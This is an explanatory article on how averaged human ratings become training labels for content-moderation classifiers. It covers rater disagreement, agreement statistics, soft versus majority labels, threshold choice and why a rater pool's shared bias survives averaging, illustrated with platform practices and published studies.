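# Training content-moderation classifiers on averaged human ratings: label noise, rater disagreement and rater bias

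## How do human ratings become the labels of a moderation classifier?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments, images and videos may stay on an online platform and how widely the platform shows them. Large platforms receive far more material than people could review, so they use classifiers for much of the first review. A classifier is a program that estimates how likely a piece of content is to break a given rule. To train one, people judge thousands or millions of posts, the platform stores each judgement as a label, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier until its estimates are close to the labels.

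People disagree about how to label posts, and they make mistakes. Platforms and researchers therefore often ask several people to rate the same post, take a vote or an average, and treat the result as the correct label.

### One comment, from policy to action

Suppose someone posts this comment under a news story about rents: "Another Ruritanian landlord. All crooks, send them back." (Ruritania is a made-up country.) The platform's written policy forbids attacks on people for their nationality. That rule is too short to apply by itself, so a policy team writes guidelines to settle whether "crooks" counts as an attack, whether a call to deport people does, and whether it matters if the writer is joking. A rating form then reduces the guidelines to a yes-or-no question that a person can answer in half a minute: does this comment attack people because of their nationality?

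The comment is called an *item*, and each person who judges it is a *rater* (also called an annotator or labeler). The platform picks five raters from its *rater pool*. Such pools can be as small as three specialists or as large as several thousand crowd workers. Three raters say yes because they read "all crooks" as a claim about Ruritanians, and two say no because they read it as a tenant complaining about landlords.

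There are two common ways to store this result. The *majority label* is the answer most raters chose, here yes, or 1. The *soft label* is the fraction who said yes, here 0.6. Either way, the comment and its label go into the training set. During training, the classifier scores each comment, and the training procedure compares the score with the label and adjusts the classifier's internal weights slightly to bring the next score closer. This is repeated many times for every comment. The classifier is not given the policy, so it can learn about attacks on nationality only from what the raters' answers have in common.

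*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify, 2025) describes this sequence from guidelines to raters to training data as the long-time industry standard. It adds that when companies revise their guidelines, relabeling old items is often impractical, so one training set can contain labels made under several versions of the guidelines.

Suppose a user posts "Ruritanians again. Send the lot home." and the deployed classifier scores the comment 0.83. The platform has set a *threshold*, the score above which it acts, and probably more than one. If it removes comments that score above 0.9 and sends those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a human moderator, this comment goes to a moderator. With a removal threshold of 0.8, the platform would have removed it immediately.

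The system can flag an item that the policy allows (a *false positive*) or miss one that breaks the policy (a *false negative*). Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse.

Both definitions depend on what the policy requires, which may differ from what the raters said. What the policy requires is usually approximated by a *reference label*, normally set by policy experts. If the experts decide that the first Ruritanian comment was only a complaint about landlords, then its majority label was wrong. Any such difference is *label noise*, whether it came from a misclick or a habit. *Rater bias* is the part of the noise that errs in the same direction across many items, or across all items of one kind. One form of rater bias is *severity*, which is high in a rater who is harsher than colleagues on everything.

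### How platforms collect the ratings

*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TikTok's labelling workflow. For rules that the company considers clear, such as the one against clickbait, one rater labels each video and quality staff recheck a random sample. For more subjective rules, such as the one on sexually suggestive content, two raters label each video independently. TikTok uses their label if they agree; otherwise, a third rater joins and the majority decides. The company uses the labels to train its moderation models and to measure how common each problem is. Human labelling costs it tens of millions of dollars a month, and in the newest version of the workflow an AI model replaces one of the human raters.

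Under the two-rater rule, the third person reviews an item only when the first two raters disagree. If both misread the guideline in the same way, their shared answer becomes the label, and the workflow records it as undisputed.

Some schemes gather more opinions. About ten crowd workers judged each comment in a widely used dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia. In 2019, YouTube explained in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* how it handled "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. External evaluators around the world judged videos against public guidelines. Each evaluated video got up to nine opinions, and YouTube required certified experts on some subjects, such as doctors for videos about medical treatments. YouTube then used the evaluators' consensus to build models that help review hundreds of thousands of hours of video every day.

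In a later post, YouTube said the evaluators judged whether a video was inaccurate or misleading, whether it was insensitive or intolerant, and whether it could do harm. The company combined the evaluators' answers into a score and trained its system to "model their decisions" across the whole site. Any video the system classed as borderline dropped in the recommendations.

YouTube's current description is less detailed. On its *Recommendations* page, YouTube says that external evaluators help it understand how "an average viewer might perceive the content", but doesn't mention nine opinions or borderline videos. It does still tell creators that human evaluators assess the quality of information in each channel and video. The change in wording matters because averaging the ratings of a representative set of viewers is, almost by definition, the right way to learn how an average viewer sees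 a video. It may be the wrong way to decide whether a video breaks a written rule, and anyone who uses it for that has to show that it works.

The nine opinions shape YouTube's search results and recommendations, but not its decisions about what to delete. YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations* distinguishes the evaluators who give these opinions from the Community Guideline reviewers, who enforce the rules and take videos down.

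The reviewers' decisions become training data by another route. According to YouTube, its most experienced moderators first test a new rule by using draft guidelines to separate violating videos from acceptable ones. Hundreds of moderators then do the same, and the company revises the guidelines until this larger group is about as accurate as the first. The findings help to train the models. After launch, the models flag videos, moderators confirm or reject the flags, and their decisions train the models further. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) describes the same loop for violent extremist videos. Appeals reveal only some of the false positives, because not every creator whose video is wrongly removed appeals. In one quarter, YouTube removed more than 5.6 million videos, received about 271,000 appeals and reinstated about 29,000 videos, or roughly one for every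 nine appeals.

### One label, three uses

A wrong label can affect more than the item it was given to. *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020), written by researchers at Facebook, lists three uses of human decisions at the company. The first is enforcement, where a mistake takes down a harmless post or leaves a harmful one up. The second is training, where wrong labels can produce an inaccurate model. The third is measuring *prevalence*, the share of what users see that violates policy, which the company estimates by having reviewers judge a sample of content.

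Suppose the raters wrongly label the comment about the Ruritanian landlord as hate speech, and make the same mistake with similar comments. The platform removes the comment, and the classifier learns to treat such complaints as hate speech, giving high scores to thousands of comments that no rater has read. When the platform samples content to estimate how much hate speech it has, raters from the same pool also count those comments as violations, so the measurement appears to confirm that the classifier is working.

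Prevalence figures are especially sensitive to labeling errors because violations are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) works through the arithmetic for Pinterest. If 0.1% of a million views are of violating content, there are 1,000 violating views. A labeler that wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,000 adds 999 false violations, so about half of the measured violations are false. Pinterest's labeler is a language model, but the same arithmetic applies to human raters. Before Pinterest relies on the model for a given policy, it compares the model's measurements with majority votes of three human ratings, so the comparison could miss a bias that the raters share.

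The Facebook researchers, who built a system called CLARA that estimates how reliable each reviewer is, also separated bias from noise. They called bias a trait of the individual, and attributed noise to subjective or ambiguous guidelines and to mistakes caused by fatigue or pressure. The distinction is useful but perhaps too simple, because an ambiguous guideline or pressure to work fast can skew a whole pool of reviewers in one direction.

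### How closely raters agree

The standard check on a set of ratings is an *agreement coefficient*. Simply counting how often raters agree is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other, because two people who say "no" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time without reading anything. The coefficient corrects for this. Cohen's kappa does it for two raters, Fleiss's kappa for three or more, and Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing ratings and graded scales. In the kappa version:

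kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give. Here are two raters who each judge 100 comments, once for a common violation and once for a rare one:

| | Common violation | Rare violation |
|---|---|---|
| Comments each rater flags | 50 | 10 |
| Both say yes | 45 | 5 |
| Both say no | 45 | 85 |
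| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the rare case, the probability that both raters say yes by chance is 0.1 × 0.1, and the probability that both say no by chance is 0.9 × 0.9, so chance agreement is 0.82. The raters agree on 90 comments in both columns. In the second column, though, when one rater says yes, the other agrees only half the time, and the platform is looking for the comments that get a yes.

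*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent source for levels on real content. The researchers sampled 540,000 public tweets from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries where English dominates on the platform. Trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's policy at the time. Three people labelled every tweet, and the researchers used the majority label. They also added four known positives to each batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the batch back if the annotator missed any.

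Even with that care, Fleiss's kappa was 0.50 overall, ranging from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. Annotators marked scams separately on part of the sample, and for those labels kappa averaged only 0.25 across languages, although raw agreement exceeded 97%. The table's second column shows a less extreme version of the same pattern.

These values are moderate, even though the annotators were well trained and had a written policy. They also don't measure whether the labels were correct. Each language or country had its own team of just three annotators, so if the three Turkish speakers had misread the policy in the same way, their kappa would have gone up. The first author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful, but this check could not catch hateful tweets that all three had missed.

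Tonneau and colleagues then used the same labels to evaluate classifiers on *precision*, the share of flagged items that really violate the policy, and *recall*, the share of violating items that the system flags. They found no threshold, in any language, that gave high values of both. Even the best conventional scorer, Google's Perspective API (now closing), mixed hateful tweets with merely offensive ones. The rankings were still useful for deciding what a human moderator should read first, because about half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. Some of the measured error presumably comes from the labels, since the classifiers made errors in separating offensive from hateful tweets, a distinction on which people also disagree.

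Combining several ratings into one label relies on the assumption that rater errors cancel when averaged. If they do, moderate agreement between raters is not a problem. Palla and colleagues credit labelled datasets with "statistical smoothing through the sheer volume of labelled examples". Tonneau and colleagues expect that several independent reviews, together with training and clear guidelines, can keep human error to a minimum. For ratings on a scale, the assumption is that harsh and lenient errors sum to about zero. For a yes-or-no vote, it is that most of the pool would pick the label the policy calls for on any given item, and that raters who get it wrong do so independently of one another.

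## Should the target be the majority vote or the fraction of raters?

The comment about the Ruritanian landlord can go into the training set with its majority label, 1, or its soft label, 0.6. A classifier trained on majority labels estimates the probability that most raters would label a comment 1, while one trained on soft labels estimates the fraction of raters who would, so a threshold of 0.8 means something different for each.

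### What the loss rewards

The training procedure measures the gap between score and label with a *loss* function, usually the *cross-entropy loss*. For a label y and a score q, both between 0 and 1, it is:

loss = −[y × log(q) + (1 − y) × log(1 − q)]

This reduces to −log(q) when the label is 1 and to −log(1 − q) when the label is 0. In both cases, it falls to zero as the score approaches the label.

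Suppose 7 of 10 raters say that a comment is a personal attack. A platform could skip the averaging and enter the comment ten times, with seven 1s and three 0s. The average loss over the ten copies is:

[7 × −log(q) + 3 × −log(1 − q)] / 10 = −[0.7 × log(q) + 0.3 × log(1 − q)]

The right-hand side is the loss for a single copy with the soft label 0.7. Training on the soft label and training on each rating separately therefore come to the same thing. (If some comments have more ratings than others, separate ratings also give those comments more weight.)

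A third option is to draw one of the ten ratings at random each time the comment appears in training. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that the expected loss equals the soft-label loss, though the random draws make training noisier, especially on items the raters disagree about. In their tests on photographs, random draws still fitted the raters' answers about as well as soft labels when the full set of votes was used, and both did much better than majority labels. With only five votes per photograph, random draws did slightly better than soft labels.

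On the 7-in-10 comment, the loss is 0.693 for a score of 0.5, 0.611 for a score of 0.7, and 1.389 for a score of 0.99. The minimum is at exactly 0.7. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, show why by splitting the loss into two parts. One part depends only on how much the raters disagreed, so training can't change it. The other, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between the raters' split and the classifier's prediction, and is zero only when the two match.

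A classifier rarely gets the same comment twice, and it has to give similar scores to comments that look similar to it. Its best possible score for a comment is therefore the average soft label of similar comments. If the platform draws its raters at random from the pool, that average is the expected fraction of the whole pool that would say yes. Adding raters makes the estimate of that fraction less noisy but doesn't change the fraction itself.

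A soft-label score predicts the fraction of raters who would flag a comment. Google's Perspective API, for example, described a toxicity score of 0.8 as indicating that eight in ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. The calculation doesn't include the platform's policy. If the guidelines forbid a comment but only a fifth of the pool recognises the violation, the best score under this target is 0.2, and training will push a correct score of 0.95 down towards it. An error that most of the pool shares will affect the score however many raters the platform hires.

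Singh and colleagues argue that when raters legitimately disagree, their split is "the correct learning target" and not a noisy estimate of something else. That seems right for politeness, one of the tasks they test, because there is no authority on politeness beyond the people who read the message. It seems less right for a written content policy, because the policy's author can say that most raters got it wrong.

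### What a majority-trained score means

If the platform stores the majority label instead, the 7-in-10 comment gets a 1, exactly like a comment that all ten raters called an attack. The classifier then learns to estimate the probability that most of an item's raters would say yes. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, build their analysis on this probability, which comes from the binomial distribution. If a share p of the pool would say yes and m raters vote independently (m being odd), it is the probability of getting more than m/2 yes votes:

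| Share of the pool that would say yes | Majority of 3 says yes | Majority of 5 says yes | Majority of 9 says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

The score from a classifier trained on majority votes thus depends on how many raters the platform used per item. Suppose 70% of raters in the pool object to a comment and the platform removes anything that scores above 0.85. With three raters per item, a perfectly trained classifier scores the comment 0.78 and it stays up. With nine, the score is 0.90 and the comment is removed, even though the share of raters who object is still 70%.

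The two targets agree at a threshold of 0.5, because if most of the rater pool would say yes, most of a random sample probably will too. A platform that acts at exactly 0.5 would therefore make almost the same decisions with either target, given a perfect classifier and plenty of data. Real classifiers have limited data, so the choice could still matter if they learn faster from one target than from the other.

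Cheng and colleagues answer this question for a simplified model in which all raters apply the same rule and make random slips. With m raters per item, a classifier trained on every rating has an error variance proportional to 1/m, compared with 1/√m for one trained on majority labels. Majority labels also make the classifier's scores overconfident by a factor that grows like √m. But majority labels can do better when the classifier's assumptions about the slips are wrong, for example because some raters are more careful than others. Adding raters then stops improving the classifier trained on every rating, while the one trained on majority labels keeps improving at the 1/√m rate.

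This is a legitimate argument for majority voting, and people who recommend soft labels tend to leave it out, but it holds only if every rater is more likely to be right than wrong on every item.

### The Wikipedia experiment

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) ran the classic test on moderation data in *Ex Machina*, a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia. They selected 115,737 comments for rating from 63 million on the site's discussion pages. About a third were a random sample, and 0.9% of these were attacks. The rest were comments that users blocked for personal attacks had made around the time of each block, and 16.9% of these were attacks.

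At least ten crowd workers judged each comment. The researchers had tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Workers had to pass a ten-question test, and further test questions appeared during the job. Krippendorff's alpha was still only 0.45.

The researchers trained simple classifiers that count short sequences of words or characters, once with majority labels and once with soft labels. They evaluated the classifiers with two measures. *AUC* is the probability, here as a percentage, that the classifier scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless comment, as classed by majority vote. The *Spearman correlation* compares the ranking of comments by score with their ranking by the fraction of raters who called them attacks.

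| Classifier and text features | AUC, majority labels | AUC, soft labels | Spearman, majority labels | Spearman, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, words | 94.62 | 95.55 | 53.16 | 65.20 |
| Logistic regression, characters | 96.18 | 96.24 | 59.20 | 66.68 |
| Neural network, words | 95.25 | 96.15 | 56.11 | 66.33 |
| Neural network, characters | 95.90 | 96.59 | 58.77 | 68.17 |

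Soft labels did better than majority labels in all eight comparisons. The large Spearman gains are unsurprising, because only the soft-label classifiers were trained on the fractions. The AUC gains are more interesting because they show that training on the fraction of raters who said yes also helped classifiers predict the majority vote. This is probably because the majority label treats a 10–0 comment and a 6–4 comment as the same, although they are different kinds of example. However, the AUC gains are small, and the 0.06-point gain for logistic regression on characters is too small to mean much.

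Wulczyn and colleagues also asked how many crowd workers their classifier could replace. They collected 20 ratings for each of 8,000 comments and, for each comment, randomly chose ten of the ratings to serve as the truth. They then used between one and ten of the remaining ratings to predict that truth, and compared these small groups with a logistic regression classifier:

| Predictor | AUC | Spearman |
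|---|---|---|
| 1 rater | 88.54 | 53.58 |
| 3 raters | 95.49 | 64.75 |
| 5 raters | 97.13 | 68.27 |
| 7 raters | 97.81 | 69.86 |
| 10 raters | 98.53 | 71.11 |
| Classifier | 97.19 | 66.02 |

The classifier beat three raters on both measures and roughly matched five on AUC. Most of the benefit of extra raters came early, so the researchers settled on ten per comment.

The table shows how well crowd workers can predict other crowd workers from the same pool. Accurate prediction, like a high kappa, does not prove that the workers interpreted Wikipedia's rule correctly.

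The researchers said that perhaps the biggest challenge for their method was that they had used 4,053 raters "whom we know little about", whose idea of a personal attack might differ from that of the Wikipedia community. They had no labels from experienced Wikipedia editors to compare with, so they couldn't measure any difference.

### Do soft labels help when there are few raters?

Most moderation datasets have far fewer than ten ratings per item. HateXplain, a public collection of 20,148 social media posts, has three. Each crowd worker marked a post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained one language model on the majority labels and another on the soft labels, and compared their accuracy on posts where the raters had agreed and posts where they hadn't:

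| | Majority labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| All test posts | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Posts with unanimous raters | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% |

Both models were about 22 points less accurate on disputed posts. The only clear benefit of soft labels was lower confidence. When the models misclassified a post on the border between hateful and offensive, the majority-trained model gave its answer an average probability of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the soft-label model. A third model, which learned to predict individual raters' labels and then averaged its predictions, was less confident still, but its accuracy on disputed posts was even lower, at 54.5%.

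Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can fix the problem and that it has to be addressed when people design the rating task. They may be right about the remedy, but the 22-point drop is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because the test labels on disputed posts are unreliable.

To see why, take a yes-or-no question on which the pool splits 60:40. If three raters happen to divide two to one, the chance that the two are on the pool's majority side is:

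3 × 0.6² × 0.4 / (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.6

So even a classifier that always gave the answer most of the pool prefers would score only 60% on such posts. HateXplain has three possible answers, so the calculation doesn't carry over exactly. Still, an accuracy of 58% on disputed posts could be fairly close to the best possible with labels like these.

The same shortage of raters probably explains why soft labels helped so little. With three ratings, the fraction for an answer can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and a post that splits the rater pool evenly will get three matching ratings a quarter of the time. The Wikipedia researchers had much finer fractions.

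Platforms that keep a single label still have to decide what to do with disputed items. *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification* (Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu, 2025) compared several rules for this on 11,021 Turkish tweets, each with three raters. Raters could tick more than one of six categories, from "no hate speech" to threats, so the votes sometimes tied. The researchers broke ties by taking the mildest tied category, the most severe, the mean or a random one, with and without giving less weight to raters who ticked several boxes. They scored the resulting classifiers on F1, which combines precision and recall.

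When the classifier only had to decide whether a tweet was hateful, the choice of tie-break made little difference on a realistic test set that included disputed tweets with a clear majority. F1 ranged from 81.4 to 84.1. Removing all disputed tweets before training gave a much lower F1 of 73.2, but the same classifier scored 88.0 when the test set also left them out. A team that removes disputed tweets from both sets would therefore overestimate how well its classifier works.

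On that cleaner test set, choosing the mildest tied category did best, with 90.6. This may be partly because of how the researchers counted votes. In the unweighted version, a rater who ticked two kinds of hate speech cast two votes for "hate", enough to tie with two raters who saw none. Choosing the mildest category then gives the label that two of the three raters chose.

A platform that already has a majority-trained classifier may not need to retrain it. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) used 9,553 Instagram comments that five raters had graded as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying. All five gave the same grade to only 4.1% of them. The researchers measured how far a majority-trained model's predictions were from the raters' actual splits, compared with the closest match that five votes per comment would allow.

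Dividing the model's raw outputs by a single number, to make it less confident, closed half of that gap without using the splits. A slightly richer adjustment fitted to the splits closed 67%, and retraining on the splits as well raised this to 70%. The adjustment worked as well with one rating per comment as with five, which fits the algebra above, since individual ratings average out to the soft label. On two other datasets, one of irony and one of abuse, the simple rescaling again accounted for most of the improvement, although on the abuse data even the best method closed only about a third of the gap.

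All of these gains are in how closely the scores match the raters. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that such measures test whether a model reproduces the human split, not whether it makes good decisions.

### How a threshold turns a fraction into a rule

If soft-label scores are accurate, a threshold works like a voting rule. Removing everything above 0.5 enforces the view of the pool's majority. A threshold of 0.9 requires near-unanimity, while a threshold of 0.2 removes anything that more than a fifth of the pool objects to. Majority labels build the 50% rule into the training data, while soft labels let the platform choose the threshold later and set a different one for each policy.

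*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Polish classifiers that screen the messages people send to chatbots. More than 1,500 volunteers gave over 60,000 ratings to 6,885 texts in five categories, including hate, crime and self-harm. The team trained its models on the percentage of raters who chose each category, so a text that 66% call hateful counts differently from a unanimous one. The paper treats safety as a matter of social consensus, not objective truth. Predicting the percentage of raters suits that purpose, provided that the volunteers, who were recruited through webinars and social media, resemble the wider society.

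To compute precision and recall, the team counted a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of raters had put it there, but counted the model as flagging the text if its score passed 0.5. If four of seven raters (57%) call a text hateful, a model that predicts this fraction perfectly gives a score of 0.57, and the evaluation records a false positive. The larger model's recall of 0.835 and F1 of 0.791 imply a precision of about 0.75, so it did flag too much by this standard, and the mismatch in thresholds could be part of the reason.

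Bielik Guard shows that soft labels are practical, but not whether they are better than majority labels, a comparison Wróbel and colleagues leave to future work. The choice of threshold had a large effect on its results. The first version flagged too many texts about crime, which the team traced to a badly set threshold. Correcting it raised the smaller model's precision on real user messages from 67% to 78%, but cut its recall from 70% to 56% on a benchmark made up almost entirely of crime-related prompts.

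Wulczyn and colleagues wanted to estimate how common attacks were, so they chose the threshold at which false positives and false negatives were equal in number and cancelled out in the total. That threshold was 0.425, where precision and recall were both 0.63. The estimated attack rate was close to the rate in the raters' labels, but more than a third of the comments that the classifier flagged were not attacks according to the majority of raters. This threshold suits research on prevalence, but a platform that used it to delete comments would make many mistakes.

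The right rule depends on the platform. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) suggest in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* that a live stream with no tolerance for sexism should try to catch whatever even a minority of raters notices, while a large general network may want to flag only posts that most users would object to. To test this, they replaced the majority label on posts rated for sexism with the answer that the fewest raters had chosen. The share of posts labeled sexist rose only from 31.5% to 34.3%, but the share that one of the trained models flagged rose from 28.3% to 48.6%.

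Small changes in labels can evidently have large effects on a classifier. But the rule is odd, because it also relabels a post as harmless when four of five raters called it sexist. A low threshold on a soft-label score would suit the strict live stream better, since it catches posts that only a minority objects to as well as those the majority objects to.

But no threshold can correct the order in which the pool ranks the comments. If 60% of the pool wrongly objects to the complaint about the Ruritanian landlord, while only 30% recognises a coded insult that the policy clearly forbids, any threshold low enough to catch the insult also removes the complaint.

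### What a score of 0.5 can hide

Even when the classifier's scores match the pool perfectly, a single fraction doesn't show why the raters disagreed. Two comments might both get a soft label of 0.5 for different reasons. The first reads, in full, "Typical Ruritanians." Without the rest of the conversation, nobody can tell whether it is an insult or a joke among friends, and a rater who saw it twice might well answer differently the second time. The second comment mocks a Ruritanian religious custom. Half of the pool sees an attack on a people, half sees fair criticism of a religion, and the raters would give the same answers if asked again.

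Showing raters the whole conversation would probably settle the first case, but it wouldn't help with the second, where someone has to decide whose reading the policy follows. The second score also depends heavily on who is in the rater pool. If the platform hired mostly religious raters, the score might rise to 0.8 even though the comment and the guidelines stayed the same.

A platform can't tell these cases apart from the votes on one comment, because a five-to-five split looks the same whatever caused it. It has to record who gave each rating and look for patterns across many comments, or ask some raters the same question twice. Most datasets keep only the totals. Bisharat and colleagues found one that recorded the raters' gender, in which people had marked short texts as ironic or not. Men and women saw irony about equally often (32% and 30%), but their majorities disagreed on 26% of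 the items. Some of those disagreements must be due to chance, since few people of either gender rated each item, but the pooled fraction would have hidden a real difference between men and women too.

HateXplain's raters highlighted the words that led to their decisions. Among posts on the border between hateful and offensive, Muhumuza and colleagues found that 73% of the pairs of raters who chose different labels had highlighted substantially overlapping words. These raters apparently noticed the same words but judged them differently, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation for their disagreement. The researchers acknowledge that three anonymous raters per post are too few to show whether the disagreement came from the raters' backgrounds or from personal quirks.

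A classifier may give a score of 0.5 to a comment on which every rater would agree, because half of the comments that look similar to it are violations and half are not. This seems to happen often. Bisharat and colleagues used their models' uncertainty to pick out the comments that had divided the raters, and the AUC was 0.54, where guessing gives 0.50. Adjusting the scores after training didn't help. A score near 0.5 is still a sensible reason to send a comment to a human moderator, but it is poor evidence that people would disagree about the comment.

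## Which errors does averaging remove, and which does it keep?

A simple model of rater error shows which errors remain after averaging, even though the votes on one comment don't show why raters disagreed. Suppose raters grade comments from 0 (harmless) to 100 (the worst hate speech), and a rater gives the comment about the Ruritanian landlord a 70 when the policy team would give it a 40.

### Four parts of a rating

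The rater's 70 is a sum of four parts:

rating = target + severity + reaction + momentary noise

70 = 40 + 12 + 8 + 10

The target is the grade the policy calls for. Severity is the rater's general harshness, which adds 12 points to every rating this person gives. The reaction is an additional bias in how the rater grades one kind of comment, here comments that criticise people of a named nationality. Momentary noise is error from causes that would change if the same person rated the comment again next week, such as tiredness or a misread word.

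Survey research and psychological testing use much the same sum, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) take their version from those fields in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. They add a term for items that are hard for everybody, which the sum above counts as a reaction that all raters share. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, who wrote a popular book on errors of judgment, call differences in severity "level noise", differences in reaction "pattern noise" and the momentary part "occasion noise" (summarised in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, 2024).

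*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) estimates a severity term for each rater. A high severity there means a high bar for calling something hateful, the reverse of the usage here. The resulting collection covers 50,070 comments and 11,143 raters, according to *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026). One number per rater can't capture a reaction to particular content. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) looked for such reactions by comparing 857 people's stereotypes of eight social groups with their labels on posts that mentioned those groups.

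Now let m raters, drawn at random from the pool, grade the same comment. Write S for the pool's average severity and R for its average reaction to this kind of comment. If the parts vary independently of one another, the expected squared error of the raters' average is:

(S + R)² + (variance of severity + variance of reaction + variance of momentary noise) / m

Only the second term shrinks as m grows. Say the pool is 5 points too harsh in general and another 10 points too harsh on comments like this one. Individual raters differ from the pool's average with a standard deviation of 10 for severity and 10 for reaction, and momentary noise has a standard deviation of 20:

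| Raters | Typical error of the average, in points | Share of squared error due to the pool's lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7 | 27% |
| 3 | 20.6 | 53% |
| 9 | 17.1 | 77% |
| 100 | 15.2 | 97% |

Averaging removes momentary noise and individual raters' quirks, even stable ones. It can't bring the error below 15 points, because the pool's average rating is 15 points from the target.

The formula assumes that each comment gets a fresh draw of raters, but in the Twitter study by Tonneau and colleagues, the same three people labelled every tweet in a language. With the numbers above, the average severity of three people would typically differ from the pool's average by about 6 points, and that same difference would shift every label they produced. In *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical model of panels and committees, Arbuzov (2026) makes the general point that a judge's persistent error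 is added again each time the judge returns. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimated how this affects statistical tests. Allowing for raters' habits across items raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset, and from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of safety ratings.

When different raters from a large pool label each comment, the classifier does much of the averaging itself during training. A thousand similar comments with one rating each cancel individual raters' quirks about as well as a hundred comments with ten ratings each. The classifier's predictions therefore depend less on how many raters label each comment than on who is in the pool.

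### What "unbiased" has to mean

Defenders of averaging tend to say that raters are unbiased on the whole, which could mean several things. One is that every rater is unbiased, with no severity and no reaction. Averaging would then work, but this assumption is far stronger than averaging needs, and hardly anyone who has managed raters would believe it.

It could instead mean that the raters' biases cancel. For example, if one rater is 10 points too harsh on comments about Ruritanians and another is 10 points too lenient, their average is right. Averaging relies on this assumption, which has to hold separately for each kind of item. If a pool of raters overrates complaints about Ruritanian landlords by 10 points and underrates coded insults by 10 points, a dataset with equal numbers of each has an average error of zero, although every label is off by 10. An audit that only compared the overall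 average with the experts' would miss these errors.

It could also mean that the raters' biases are unrelated to content. For example, a pool might grade every comment 5 points too harshly. The grades would still put the comments in the right order, so a platform that knows this could raise its threshold by 5 points and make the right decisions. The bias would do more damage in a prevalence estimate, where nobody applies a threshold to the average.

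Averaging also fails to remove random errors from yes-or-no ratings, because the errors on any one comment all go in the same direction. The correct answer for a harmless comment is 0, so every error is a 1. If every rater misclicks a tenth of the time, then as more raters are added, the soft label approaches 0.1 for a plainly harmless comment and 0.9 for a plain violation. A majority vote removes these errors under the conditions of the jury theorem, described below.

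### Unbiased relative to what?

Whether a rating is wrong depends on the standard it is judged against. Suppose 60% of the pool says that the landlord comment attacks people for their nationality, but the policy team has ruled that it doesn't. By the policy's standard, the pool's answer is far too harsh. If a survey finds that 60% of the general public also sees an attack, the pool matches public opinion on this comment. If 85% of Ruritanians see one, the pool is too lenient by their standard. The platform can't determine which standard to use from the ratings alone.

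Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* explains that classical test theory, the basis of many reliability statistics, defines an item's "true score" as the expected rating from all raters. Under that definition, a pool of raters can't be biased, because its average is the true score. Averaged ratings do approach the true score, and the term can make them sound correct, but this doesn't show whether they approach the label the policy requires.

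Chew and colleagues show with real data that the standard used to define an error can change whether someone blames errors mainly on the items or on the annotators. Four annotators judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later they reviewed the pooled answers and reasons without knowing whose they were. The researchers first counted an answer as an error if it differed from the consensus. By this standard the error rate depended mainly on the item, with a standard deviation of 0.74 across items (on a log-odds scale) and 0.30 across annotators. They then counted an answer as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. The standard deviation fell to 0.05 across items and rose to 1.19 across annotators. With only four annotators, the exact figures deserve little weight.

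Theorems about majority votes assume that some fact makes one answer correct regardless of how the vote turns out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, this fact can be a social agreement, as long as people reach it before they vote. A policy team's ruling therefore qualifies if the team makes it before the raters vote and doesn't adjust it to match their ratings. The question "Is this comment toxic?" isn't enough to establish a correct answer, because it doesn't specify whose reaction counts. From here on, the target is the policy team's ruling.

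### Agreement is not accuracy

A bathroom scale that reads 5 pounds too heavy every morning is *reliable*, meaning it gives similar results under similar conditions. It is less *valid* than an accurate scale, because validity is how well a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure. Agreement coefficients measure raters' reliability.

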